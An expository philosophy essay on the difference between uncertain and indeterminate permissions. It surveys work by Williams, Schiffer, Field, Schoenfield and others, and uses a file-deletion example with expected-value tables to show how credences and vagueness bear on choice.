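# Deciding when a permission is indeterminate rather than uncertain

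## An uncertain permission and an indeterminate one

Whether an act is permissible usually depends on the facts and on the rule, and doubt can come from either. A permission is uncertain when someone knows what the rule demands but lacks a fact that would supply the answer. If the rule, as it stands, does not settle the case even for someone who knows every relevant fact, philosophers call the permission indeterminate. Decision theory has a standard treatment for uncertainty but several rival proposals for indeterminacy. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, J. Robert G. Williams (2017) found no consensus on how indeterminacy should enter moral deliberation, or rational decision in general.

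Suppose an assistant, which could be a person or a piece of software, has instructions to delete abandoned files from a shared folder and may not delete any others. It comes to a batch of old design files. In version U (for uncertain), the instructions define "abandoned" as untouched for 12 months, but the usage log is missing. In version I (for indeterminate), the log is intact and shows that the files have been untouched for 11 months, but nobody has defined "abandoned".

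The assistant can permanently delete the files, move them to an archive from which anyone can restore them, or leave them where they are. The payoffs depend on whether deletion is permitted.

| | Deletion permitted | Deletion forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −30 |
| Archive | +7 | −3 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative. Deleting the files finishes the job if deletion is permitted, but if it is forbidden, the assistant destroys something it had no right to destroy. Archiving brings most of the benefit of deletion, and if deletion was forbidden, a few colleagues are irritated at having to fetch their files back.

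In version U the assistant can assign a credence, a degree of confidence from 0 to 1, to the claim that deletion is permitted. The dates on neighbouring files might make it 0.6 confident that this batch has sat for a year, and so 0.6 confident that deletion is permitted. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, weighted by credence. Delete has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6, Archive has 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × (−3) = 3, and Leave has 0. Archive is best here and, with these payoffs, at every credence between 0.3 and 0.9. Leave is best below that range, and Delete is best above it.

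The assistant knows that Archive is not the best of the three options, since Delete would be better if deletion is permitted and Leave would be better if it is forbidden. It still has good reason to choose Archive, because choosing either of the others would mean guessing whether deletion is permitted. Philosophers often call choices like this Jackson cases, after Frank Jackson, although, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Donald Regan and Derek Parfit gave examples too.

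It is much less clear how to do this arithmetic in version I. The assistant already has the log, and a second copy would show 11 months again.

### Sharpenings

The files in version I are a borderline case of "abandoned" because the word neither clearly applies to them nor clearly fails to apply. Many borderline cases can be settled by a better test. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, a boy looks neither clearly obese nor clearly not obese until his mother calculates his body mass index. The entry defines an absolute borderline case as one that no possible inquiry could settle, and version I supposes a case of this kind. Epistemicists, who think every vague word has a sharp boundary that we cannot find, would say that this too is a case of ignorance.

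A useful way to describe such a case is to list the word's sharpenings, which are the admissible ways to make it exact. "Abandoned" could mean untouched for six months, or for nine, 12 or 18 months. The design files are abandoned on the first two sharpenings but not on the last two. "Untouched since lunch" is not admissible, because it would include files that people are plainly still using. A sharpening that counts files idle for 11 months as abandoned must also count otherwise similar files idle for 14 months. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, drew the same limit with colours, where a sharpening that classes a borderline patch as red must also class a redder one as red.

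A claim that is true on every sharpening is determinately true. Files that nobody has opened for five years are determinately abandoned, so deleting them is determinately permissible. Files that somebody edited this morning are determinately not abandoned. Files last opened 11 months ago are abandoned on some sharpenings and not on others, so the permission to delete them is indeterminate. But on every sharpening they are either abandoned or not, so it is determinate that deletion is either permitted or forbidden, though deletion is neither determinately permitted nor determinately forbidden. The table above therefore still covers version I. Its two columns exhaust the possibilities in both versions, but they represent two ways the world might be in U and two groups of sharpenings in I.

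Williams tested the difference between uncertainty and indeterminacy by applying one table of payoffs to both. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to step into a machine, and a broker offers him an investment that will pay out to Omega, the person who steps out. Investing is worth +100 if Omega is Alpha and −100 if he is someone else; refusing is worth +10 and −90 respectively. If there is a 50 per cent chance that Omega is Alpha, the expected values are 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so Alpha should invest. If it is instead indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, the four values can stay the same, but the two outcomes no longer have probabilities, so Alpha can't combine the values into expected values.

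Keeping the numbers fixed is a simplification, as Williams acknowledged for his own table. In version U, a recent visit to the files is evidence that somebody still needs them, so part of the −30 may be a colleague's lost work. In version I, deletion has the same physical effects on every sharpening, including who, if anyone, misses the files. The 40-point gap between the columns can therefore only represent the wrong of acting without permission, plus any trouble that follows if others think the deletion was forbidden. If that wrong is small, the gap should be smaller. If a forbidden deletion scored, say, +5, Delete would be the best option in both columns, and the indeterminacy would no longer affect the choice.

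### Half a promise to Mary

Moral philosophers have their own version of the pair. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) imagined that you have promised to vote for Mary as party president and then learn that Fred, her rival, has much better policies. They then made the promise doubtful. You know you indicated, some time ago at a lively party, that you would vote for her, and you are pretty sure, though far from certain, that this amounted to a promise. They asked how an absolutist, who thinks one must never break a promise, should treat this doubt.

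Williams changed the case so that you now recall exactly what you said to Mary and roughly how drunk you were when you said it. Your words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly too drunk to make a binding promise nor clearly sober enough. You have all the facts, but they leave it indeterminate whether you promised.

In both stories, an absolutist can correctly say that you ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to. Williams calls this the objective ought. It depends on the rule and the facts, whatever you know about them, and it doesn't help you decide how to vote in either story. You need guidance that fits the information you have. Williams, following Smith and Jackson, calls this the decision ought, also known as the subjective ought.

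The objective ought and the decision ought already differ in version U of the folder. Objectively, the assistant ought to delete the files if they have sat for 12 months and leave them if they have not. With a credence of 0.6, it ought to decide to archive them. In version I, the objective ought does not settle whether to delete the files or leave them, so the decision ought has no settled verdict to approximate.

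The decision ought may still be settled. Williams argues that the whole purpose of a decision ought is to give advice that somebody can carry out. A person with two options can act on "do either" but not on "do neither". Williams therefore rejects theories that turn every indeterminate case into a dilemma in which each option is wrong. The argument is persuasive, but it rules out only one kind of answer.

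### Allowed by the rule, and best overall

Rules can allow foolish acts, and they can forbid acts that would do more good than keeping the rule. In the folder, "permitted" means allowed by the instruction, and "best" means highest in its column of the table. Suppose too that the instruction restricts deletion only, so that the assistant is always free to move files or leave them (it may disappoint its employer by leaving them, but it oversteps nothing). The three options then look like this:

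| | Allowed by the instruction | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | on some sharpenings | on some sharpenings |
| Archive | on every sharpening | on none |
| Leave | on every sharpening | on some sharpenings |

Archive is determinately allowed and determinately not best. That row is very hard to describe if we treat being allowed and being best as the same thing.

The philosophical literature often treats an option as permissible only if it is among the best. *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales 2017), for example, counts an option as permissible on a sharpening only if nothing else is better on that sharpening. This is natural enough for a theory of rational choice, or for a morality that always demands the best. But it would make Archive determinately impermissible, even though no reading of the instruction forbids it. So a result about permissibility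 in Bales's sense has to be translated before the assistant can use it to decide what it may do to the files.

Bales also distinguishes permissibility from choiceworthiness. An option is choiceworthy if it is reasonable to choose given everything the chooser knows, including that the matter is indeterminate. Choiceworthiness plays roughly the same role as Williams's decision ought. The third question about Archive, and the one still in dispute, is whether an option can be choiceworthy when it is not best on any sharpening.

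In the case of the vote for Mary, it can be indeterminate whether the rule forbids voting for Fred even when it is determinate what you ought to do. An absolutist would deny this, because for them nothing else counts once there is a promise. But most people think consequences can outweigh a promise. If Fred is so much better that you should vote for him even if you had clearly promised Mary your vote, it makes no difference that the promise is borderline. If Fred is only slightly better, a clear promise would outweigh the difference, so with a borderline promise it is indeterminate whom you ought to vote for.

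### Where the indeterminacy comes from

The most obvious source of indeterminacy is a vague word in the rule itself, such as "abandoned". Williams's moral examples are promising, killing, innocence and personhood. The rule need not be a prohibition. If a theory only scores outcomes and takes off points for each broken promise, the score is indeterminate whenever someone breaks what is only a borderline case of a promise.

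A rule can also be exact while the thing it refers to is vague. "Keep your promises" might contain no vague word, but if a father has promised not to work at the weekend, it would still be unclear whether a long work call on Friday evening breaks his promise. Williams gives the example of a contract to install a water main safely, where the vague word is "safe". Since people can promise, contract or legislate in whatever words they like, nearly any vagueness in the language can become vagueness about what someone is obliged to do. The folder is probably a case of this kind, because the assistant's duty to stay within its instructions may be exact, but the instructions are in ordinary English, which can be vague.

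The third source of indeterminacy, which doesn't depend on the meaning of words, is the lack of a fixed exchange rate between two values. Suppose someone with a bag of goods to give away can turn left, to a charity for the homeless, or right, to a charity for the arts. Even if they know how much suffering one gift would relieve and how much art the other would make possible, it can be indeterminate which gift is better. Following the philosopher John Broome, Williams holds that there is no fact about how much extra art is worth one more night of somebody sleeping rough, though Ruth Chang disputes that this is indeterminacy at all. The same problem arises in weighing promises against consequences, because there will be a middling Fred whose advantage is neither clearly enough to outweigh a promise nor clearly too little. Even the folder table depends on an exchange rate, because it puts tidy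 storage and a breach of permission on one scale. Without such a rate, the numbers in the table would be indeterminate, as well as the choice of column.

Even a very careful theory might not settle every case, because permissibility itself seems to have no sharp boundary. Williams gives the example of how much blood one may draw from a person. A very small amount is fine and a very large amount is not, but it is hard to believe that a single drop makes the difference. Philosophers call a run of tiny steps like this a sorites series. Usage varies, and Peterson (2023), in *Moral Indeterminacy and Vagueness*, calls whatever is open to such a series "vague" and reserves "indeterminate" for cases that are unsettled in some other way. By that usage the folder is vague. Such a series doesn't show where the vagueness comes from, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that every act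 is either determinately permissible or determinately not.

Still, a borderline fact does not always produce a borderline permission. A moral theory could hold that when it is borderline whether someone made a promise, they have no duty to keep it. The voter in Williams's story would then be free to vote for Fred. Similarly, the folder's owner could instruct the assistant not to delete a file if it is unclear whether the file is abandoned. The design files would still be borderline cases of abandoned files, but deleting them would be determinately forbidden. This instruction will not settle every case, because "unclear" is vague too. Sooner or later the assistant will meet a file, perhaps one untouched for two years, for which it is borderline whether its status is unclear.

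## Telling which kind of case you face

The two versions of the folder example were labeled as uncertain or indeterminate. In practice, an assistant notices only that it can't tell whether it may delete the files. It then has to work out whether it is missing a fact or the rule doesn't settle the question. Three questions help, though each can mislead.

### Would more evidence settle it?

The obvious test is whether further evidence would settle the question. The missing log would settle it in version U, but no evidence would in version I.

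One danger is deciding too soon that a question has no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness notes that you can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, though the question sounds unanswerable. New techniques can also settle questions that looked hopeless. Murder inquiries sometimes stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Before the assistant concludes that nothing settles the status of the design files, it should look for a storage policy or for signs of how the owner treated similar batches.

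Lost evidence is also easy to mistake for indeterminacy. If a fire destroyed the only log, nobody will ever learn when the files were last opened. But there was a last time, so under the 12-month definition the permission is still only uncertain. The test therefore has to cover evidence that nobody can now obtain.

Asking the owner is a harder case, because her answer could be either evidence or a new rule. The encyclopedia contrasts ambiguity with vagueness. Someone who says "child" can explain afterwards that she meant a young person and not somebody's offspring, since the word has both senses. She can't make "child" literally mean anyone under 18 just by intending it. In the same way, if the owner replies that "abandoned" means 12 months and points to the policy, she has supplied a missing fact, and the case was uncertain. If she thinks for a moment and says "call it nine months", she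 has made a new rule, which doesn't show that the question already had an answer. The assistant can act on either reply.

### Do informed judges agree?

The assistant could also show the log and the instructions to several competent colleagues. If they know all the facts and still disagree, or if each gives different answers at different times, the files are probably a borderline case. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Crispin Wright and Stewart Shapiro hold that one competent speaker can apply a word to a borderline case while another withholds it, and neither is at fault.

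But disagreement has many other causes. One colleague may know something the others don't, two may be using the word in different senses, or somebody may be wrong. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) imagines Bernard, a slaveholder in the United States in the early 1800s. Bernard is 90 per cent sure that he has a duty to beat slaves who disobey, but has begun to doubt it after hearing some compelling abolitionist speeches. He wavers, and his neighbours disagree with the abolitionists, but the question is nowhere near borderline.

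Changes in people's confidence are one clue. A professor who writes "judgment" won't doubt his spelling when he learns that "judgement" is also acceptable. But according to the encyclopedia, someone who concedes that her ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" can no longer claim to know that it is seaworthy. So if the colleagues become less sure when they hear that they are split, that fits a borderline case. If they stay just as sure, they may be arguing about something that has an answer, though people can be stubborn about borderline cases too. A minority of fluent speakers even draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, so one colleague's confident answer is weak evidence that the word has a sharp boundary.

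### Is it in the middle of a series of tiny steps?

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, described a father, Darryl, watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and the lapses in between form a sorites series. The folder has a similar series, from files somebody opened yesterday to files nobody has opened for five years. A case in the middle of such a series is a good candidate for indeterminacy.

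But a rule can be exact even when cases differ by tiny steps. In version U, the assistant may delete files that have been idle for 12 months but not files one day short of that, because the definition sets an exact cutoff. The test therefore depends on a view about whether the rule is exact, and moral theories disagree about this. Schoenfield notes that a utilitarianism that always required the most pleasure would leave no permissions vague, provided it was never vague which outcome contained the most. Under that theory, a single second of Darryl's inattention could determine whether he acted permissibly.

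Some indeterminate cases don't belong to a series of small steps. One example in the encyclopedia is whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. No such series leads up to that question, and examining the man wouldn't answer it. So if the assistant can't find a series, it shouldn't conclude that the rule has an answer.

### Three batches of files

Each version of the folder is a clear case of one kind, but many real cases are mixed. Suppose that in version M the log is damaged and "abandoned" is undefined. The surviving entries suggest that somebody last opened the files five years ago (credence 0.5), 11 months ago (0.3) or last week (0.2).

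| | Version U | Version I | Version M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a complete log settle it? | Yes | No | Yes, unless the date is 11 months ago |
| Would colleagues who had seen the log agree? | Yes | No | Yes, unless the date is 11 months ago |
| Are the files mid-series? | No, the line is at 12 months | Yes | Only if the date is 11 months ago |

For version U, the earlier calculation at a credence of 0.6 extends to any credence p that deletion is permitted:

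| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete | 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30 |
| Archive | 7p − 3(1 − p) = 10p − 3 |
| Leave | 0 |

Archive beats Leave when 10p − 3 is above 0, which means p is above 0.3. Delete beats Archive when 40p − 30 is above 10p − 3, which means p is above 0.9. At p = 0.5, the values are −10 for Delete, 2 for Archive and 0 for Leave. If archiving were impossible, the assistant should delete only when p is above 0.75.

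Frank Jackson's original case has the same structure. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a doctor called Jill can give a patient with a skin complaint one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint. Of the other two, one would cure him and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, death −100 and relief 90, drug A has an expected value of 90 and each of the others has 0. So it would be a mistake for Jill to choose whichever drug was most likely to be best.

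The same payoffs determine how much effort the assistant should spend looking for the log. With the log, it would delete the files if permitted and leave them if not, for an expected value of 10p. Archiving without the log has an expected value of 10p − 3. The log is therefore worth 3 points at any credence between 0.3 and 0.9. In version I, a second copy of the log is worth nothing.

In version M the credence that deletion is permitted depends on the sharpening. It is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if 11 months counts as abandoned, and 0.5 if not. On these two kinds of sharpening, Delete is worth 2 and −10 respectively, Archive 5 and 2, and Leave 0 on both. Archive is best on both, so the assistant can choose it without settling what "abandoned" means. It should still look for the missing entries if the search takes little effort. They have a 70 per cent chance of settling whether deletion is permitted,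 so they are worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points if the assistant would archive the files anyway on finding an 11-month date.

### Is indeterminacy a kind of ignorance?

Version I would be easy if it were really a case like U, because the assistant would need only a credence that the files are abandoned, and the rest would be arithmetic. Williams finds this reduction attractive for its economy but odd at first sight. Someone who is uncertain can wonder about the answer, gather evidence and hope. These attitudes seem out of place for someone who knows that there is no fact to find.

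Schoenfield's paper suggests that this is less clear for moral questions. She remarks that even a great apple connoisseur is unlikely to lose sleep over the colour of a Kidd's Orange Red, an apple that is a borderline case of "red". Borderline permissions, however, do keep us awake. People who lie awake over them may be confused about what there is to discover, but we can't reject the reduction just by saying that nobody wonders about borderline cases.

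The best-known defence of the reduction is epistemicism. Timothy Williamson's version explains why we can't find the sharp boundary of a word like "abandoned". The boundary depends on how the whole community uses the word, and slight changes in usage would move it. Suppose the boundary is at 340 days and someone guesses this correctly. If a few other offices had used the word a little differently, the boundary might have been at 338, and the same guess would have been wrong. Williamson argues that a belief that could so easily have been false isn't knowledge. On this view the uncertainty has an unusual source but is otherwise ordinary, and Williams sees no clear reason to treat it differently from uncertainty due to bad memory or unreliable testimony.

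Many philosophers find it incredible that rough everyday words could have such exact boundaries. Williams sets this complaint aside and concentrates on a problem with moral words, which comes from Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's thought experiment Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that on Earth our use of the word "permissible" tracks some consequentialist property, which depends on how good an act's results are. On Twin Earth, a planet very like ours, people also use the word to guide action and to praise and blame one another, but their use tracks whether an act accords with Kant's categorical imperative. Visitors from Earth who noticed that the locals had different opinions would think they disagreed with them about what is permissible, not that the word had another meaning there.

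If that is right, "permissible" keeps its meaning even when usage changes a great deal. Williamson's explanation needs the meaning to be sensitive to usage, since he says we can't know where the boundary is because small changes in usage would shift it. An epistemicist might answer that the meaning could stay roughly the same through large changes in usage and still shift slightly. Williams replies that the thought experiment is just as convincing when the two communities differ only over borderline cases. In Schoenfield's example of this kind, members of a community called Liberal call it permissible to look away for 50 seconds in a case like Darryl's, while we call it impermissible. It seems natural to say that we disagree with them about what Darryl may do.

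Schoenfield concludes that if moral realism is true, moral vagueness is ontic, meaning it lies in how things are and would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. By moral realism she means the view that moral facts are part of the world's basic structure, whatever we think about them. But Sud, in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, argues that a realist can trace the vagueness to language alone by tying the meaning of moral words to their role in our thinking. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, holds that the recent arguments against the epistemicist treatment fail, and Domosławski (2022) defends a refined epistemicist account of how words, including moral words, get their meanings. The stability objection is therefore a serious problem for Williamson's view, but it hasn't settled the debate.

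The objection is also limited to cases where "permissible" itself is vague. "Abandoned" is not a moral word, and its meaning does seem to shift with usage, as Williamson requires. If people in another office called any file abandoned after a month, a visitor would decide that they meant something different by the word, and wouldn't accuse them of a mistake about abandonment. The objection therefore doesn't affect his account of most vague instructions and contracts.

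For those cases, Williams thinks another theory is more promising. He and Elizabeth Barnes have developed an account on which some matters are unsettled in the world itself, and Barnes and Ross Cameron have applied it to the future. It may be indeterminate today whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, but we can still be uncertain about it in the ordinary way. If moral indeterminacy works like this, we can also be uncertain in the ordinary way about what is permissible, and the indeterminacy doesn't depend on shifts in the meaning of "permissible".

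Williams has a reservation about this theory. Williamson challenged his opponents to say how their view of borderline cases differs from his. One good reply is that people take a special attitude to what they know to be indeterminate, but Barnes and Cameron can't give it, because on their account the attitude is ordinary uncertainty. The comparison with trains also has a weakness. It is easier to see what a credence is for when we will eventually learn the answer. Somebody can check by tomorrow night whether the trains ran, but we will never learn whether a 50-second lapse was permissible.

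Some theories rule out treating indeterminacy as a kind of uncertainty. Derek Parfit suggested that borderline claims are neither true nor false. Williams argues that if so, we should have no confidence in them at all, which leaves no middling credence to put into the calculation. Choices between very different values are also hard to treat as uncertainty, because a small bonus to one option doesn't settle the choice the way it would if the options were equally good.

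### Doubt about facts and doubt about morals

Even if indeterminacy produces ordinary uncertainty, that uncertainty might be about the facts or about what matters. Williams illustrates the difference with a button that will either give everyone a headache or put good food on the table. If you don't know which it will do, your uncertainty is factual. Your uncertainty is normative if you know exactly what will happen to a woman who enters a computer simulation of her perfect life, but are unsure whether that outcome is good for her.

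Williams believes that only factual uncertainty affects what a person ought to decide. He shows why this matters with a rule that gives an outcome a value of 1 if it has a certain feature and 0 if it lacks it. One act will lead to a borderline case of the feature, and the alternative has an expected value of 0.8. If the uncertainty is factual and you divide your credence evenly, the first act has an expected value of 0.5, so you should choose the alternative. If the uncertainty is normative, you ought to choose the first act if its value is 1 and reject it if its value is 0, but you don't know which value it has.

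In version I of the folder, setting aside normative uncertainty would remove the case for archiving. If the uncertainty is factual and the credence is 0.5, Archive is the best option, with a value of 2. If the uncertainty is normative and we set it aside, the assistant ought to delete the files if the correct boundary makes them abandoned and leave them if it doesn't. Archive isn't the best option in either case, so it can't be what the assistant ought to choose.

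When a moral principle is vague, Williams leans towards calling the resulting uncertainty factual, but he knows of no compelling argument either way. You can know every detail of an outcome and still not know its value, which suggests ignorance about value. But you also know the moral rule and are unsure only how it applies, which suggests ignorance of a fact. He is more definite about vague promises, which seem to him to produce factual uncertainty. In the folder case the vagueness is likewise in the instruction, so on the epistemicist reduction the assistant may do the arithmetic.

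Other philosophers think that normative uncertainty should count as well. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine that Alice could spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. They argue that we won't resolve such questions soon and must decide what to do in the meantime, so we need to know how to act while uncertain. It also seems a mistake, when every theory you take seriously allows one option, to choose another that they all condemn.

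Their default is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory. Alice would score each option under each theory and weight the scores by her credence in the theories. In Williams's example, this method gives the borderline outcome 0.5 whether the uncertainty is factual or normative, so the sure 0.8 ranks higher.

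Harman holds that moral uncertainty is usually irrelevant to what someone ought to do, even given everything they believe. She compares two people who are each 90 per cent confident that they should keep a promise. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise at the shooting range, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, but after hearing some conservative speeches he has a 10 per cent credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If we weigh moral credences as we weigh factual ones, and the conservative view treats the wrong as grave enough, Bob ought to break his promise. Harman finds this plainly false. Barbara should not shoot because she might kill someone, but Bob has no comparable reason to break his promise. Her main argument is that if moral credences determined what one ought to do,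 being convinced of a false moral view would excuse wrongdoing, which she denies.

Bob's case is persuasive partly because the view tempting him is so clearly wrong. Alice's doubt is reasonable, and telling her to do whatever morality in fact requires doesn't help her much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Abelard Podgorski's argument that when someone's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other, ignoring the moral beliefs can lead them to choose an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative. In *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain*, Hicks takes a middle position, arguing that moral requirements are objective but that a person's moral uncertainty affects which of them apply to that person.

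Anyone who wants to take moral uncertainty into account has to compare the stakes of rival theories. It is very hard to say whether a utilitarian's objection to letting four more people die is larger or smaller than a Kantian's objection to killing one. The problem is much less serious for different sharpenings of one word. Two readings of "abandoned" can differ only in which files the permission covers, with deleting a file without permission equally bad on both, so they can share a single scale of values. A choice between a charity for the homeless and one for the arts is harder because the scale itself is unsettled.

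## How confident to be in a claim that has no settled answer

Suppose the assistant is certain that it faces version I, where the claim "this deletion is permitted" is indeterminate. To use the expected-value calculation, it needs a credence in that claim, and philosophers disagree about what the credence should be.

Most of the proposals are exclusionary, which is the term Santorio and Williams (2022) use in *Indeterminacy and Triviality* for answers that say nobody should fully believe a claim while doubting that it is determinate. The assistant could be half confident that it may delete the files, suspend judgement, reject the claim outright or take some special attitude reserved for vague matters, but on all of these answers it should not be sure. The answers put different numbers into the calculation, though, and some of those numbers change which option comes out best.

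### A number in the middle

The simplest proposal is that credence in a claim should equal the share of sharpenings on which the claim is true. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, develops this idea from work by David Lewis, Hans Kamp and Dorothy Edgington. If a claim is true on 90 per cent of the sharpenings, it is determinate to degree 0.9, and someone who knows this should have a credence of 0.9 in it. The design files are abandoned on two of the four sharpenings listed earlier, so the assistant's credence that they are abandoned should be 0.5. Archiving them is then the best option, as it would be if the assistant were merely uncertain.

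The proposal also combines easily with ordinary uncertainty. In version M, where the damaged log leaves a 0.3 chance that somebody last opened the files 11 months ago, half of that 0.3 counts towards permission. The credence in permission is therefore 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, and Archive is the best option, with a value of 3.5.

Counting sharpenings is harder. The four in the list were only examples. If any cutoff from six to 18 months is admissible and we measure in months, the files are abandoned on 5/12 of the range, or about 0.42. If we measure in ratios, so that doubling the cutoff always counts as the same distance, the share is about 0.55. Neither measure is obviously right. Williams takes no position on whether we can compare the number of sharpenings in two groups when there are infinitely many. He suggests that the weights might instead come from, for instance, how well a group of sharpenings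 fits the way people use the word. The choice of measure makes no difference in the folder, because archiving is best at every credence between 0.3 and 0.9. But if the assistant could only delete the files or leave them, it would need a credence above 0.75 to delete, and for somewhat older files the choice of measure could determine whether it should.

N. J. J. Smith also defends middling credences, but he starts from the idea that truth comes in degrees. If "the files are abandoned" is half true, it seems natural to half believe it. Counting sharpenings gives the same credence if half of them make the claim true. The two approaches can differ over compound claims. In standard fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, "the files are abandoned and not abandoned" is half true when each part is. Counting sharpenings gives it a credence of 0, because no sharpening makes a contradiction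 true.

### Schiffer's second kind of belief

A credence of 0.5 in version I looks the same as the credence of someone waiting to see how a coin landed. Stephen Schiffer argued in *The Things We Mean* (2003) that these are different attitudes. He called the attitude toward the coin standard partial belief and the other vagueness-related partial belief. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, describes the latter as ambivalence, in which someone feels pulled both ways but doesn't think there is a determinate answer to discover.

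Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, illustrates the difference with soldiers marching past, each a little shorter than the one before. As they pass, you become less confident that the man in front of you is tall. It would be natural to say that each man is less likely than the last to be over five foot ten, but odd to say that he is less likely to be tall, as if you might find that out by measuring him.

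The two attitudes also seem to combine differently. In an example of Schiffer's that Wright retells, somebody plucks out Tom Cruise's hairs one at a time, and he gains a little fat with each hair lost. Eventually he is borderline bald and borderline fat. You can't count his hairs or weigh him, but you are 0.6 confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs and 0.6 confident that he weighs over 220 pounds. If these are independent, your confidence that both are true should be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But if you are hesitantly inclined to call him bald and hesitantly inclined to call him fat, it seems reasonable to be just as inclined to call him both. Under Schiffer's rule for such cases, your confidence in a conjunction equals the lower of your confidences in its two parts.

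Whether the assistant multiplies its confidence in each claim or takes the lower value could change what it does. Suppose its instructions allow it to delete only files that are both abandoned and bulky, the design files are borderline on both counts, and it half believes each claim. If it multiplies, its confidence that deletion is permitted is 0.25, below the 0.3 threshold, so it should leave the files alone. If it takes the lower value, its confidence is 0.5 and it should archive them. Counting sharpenings gives the same answer as multiplying, provided that any sharpening of "abandoned" can go with any sharpening of "bulky". The example assumes that vagueness-related beliefs can weight payoffs as credences do, which a rule for combining beliefs doesn't establish.

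Wright notes that if Schiffer is right about the psychology, epistemicism has a problem. If "bald" has a hidden sharp boundary, our doubts about it should combine like our doubts about the number of hairs. But the evidence for Schiffer's claim is mainly what strikes philosophers as reasonable to say about Tom. Wright concedes that his own account, on which confidence in one verdict gradually falls along a series and confidence in the opposite verdict then rises, may simplify how people judge borderline cases. An epistemicist could also treat the pattern Schiffer describes as a common mistake, since people often fail to multiply ordinary probabilities.

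Schiffer's rules have a more definite problem. MacFarlane adapts an example from Rosanna Keefe in which Tek is taller than Tim and both are borderline tall. Suppose your vagueness-related belief is 0.5 that Tek is tall and 0.4 that Tim is tall. Your belief that Tek is not tall is then also 0.5. By the rule for conjunctions, you should believe "Tim is tall and Tek is not" to degree 0.4, the same as "Tim and Tek are both tall". But Tim is shorter than Tek, so the first claim is false on every sharpening, and counting sharpenings gives it 0.

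MacFarlane also shows that Schiffer's rules can contradict one another. Schiffer required the two kinds of belief in a claim and in its negation to add up to 1. MacFarlane imagines John, who is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is. For all John knows, Frank could be clearly bald, clearly not bald or borderline, and Mary could be clearly tall, clearly not tall or borderline. The first two columns below follow from John's credences about hairs and heights, and the third comes from applying Schiffer's rules to "Frank is bald and Mary is tall".

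| | Frank is bald | Mary is tall | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard belief that it is so | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Standard belief that it is not | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Vagueness-related belief that it is so | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Vagueness-related belief that it is not | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The 0.03 is missing because the rules multiply degrees of standard belief but take the lower or higher of the vagueness-related ones. MacFarlane still finds the idea of two kinds of belief compelling and thinks it needs a proper theory.

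Wright objects to another part of Schiffer's account, which uses these beliefs to explain what a borderline case is. Roughly, Schiffer held that Tom is borderline bald if someone in ideal conditions could have a vagueness-related belief that he is bald, produced by their concept of baldness. If the concept produces the belief, Wright argues, then something about the concept already makes it vague, and the belief is only an effect. If it doesn't, the same kind of belief could arise about anything (a neurological disorder might cause one about whether it will snow), so it would no longer pick out borderline cases. This is a serious objection to Schiffer's definition, but someone could drop the definition and still hold that the assistant's attitude to the files is a special kind of partial belief.

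### No confidence either way

Hartry Field thinks it is misguided even to speculate about a question that has no determinate answer. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (Field 2000) models a thinker who treats such questions this way. The model starts with ordinary probabilities, which Field regards as a mathematical device and not as anyone's real beliefs. The thinker's degree of belief in a claim is the probability that the claim is determinately true, and the degree of belief in its negation is the probability that the claim is determinately false. These two degrees of belief add up to 1 minus the probability that the claim is indeterminate.

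In version M, the deletion has a 0.5 probability of being determinately permitted, 0.2 of being determinately forbidden and 0.3 of being neither. Field's thinker therefore believes "permitted" to degree 0.5 and "forbidden" to degree 0.2. In version I, both degrees of belief are 0, but the thinker is still certain that the deletion is either permitted or forbidden, because it is determinate that one or the other holds. Field can therefore keep the ordinary laws of logic while giving up the law that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

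Field distinguishes this from the familiar idea that someone with poor evidence should hold a range of credences open. He thinks that when a question has a settled answer, a precise credence is neither compulsory nor misguided. But for someone who knows that Joe is a borderline case of "rich", a precise credence that Joe is rich is misguided.

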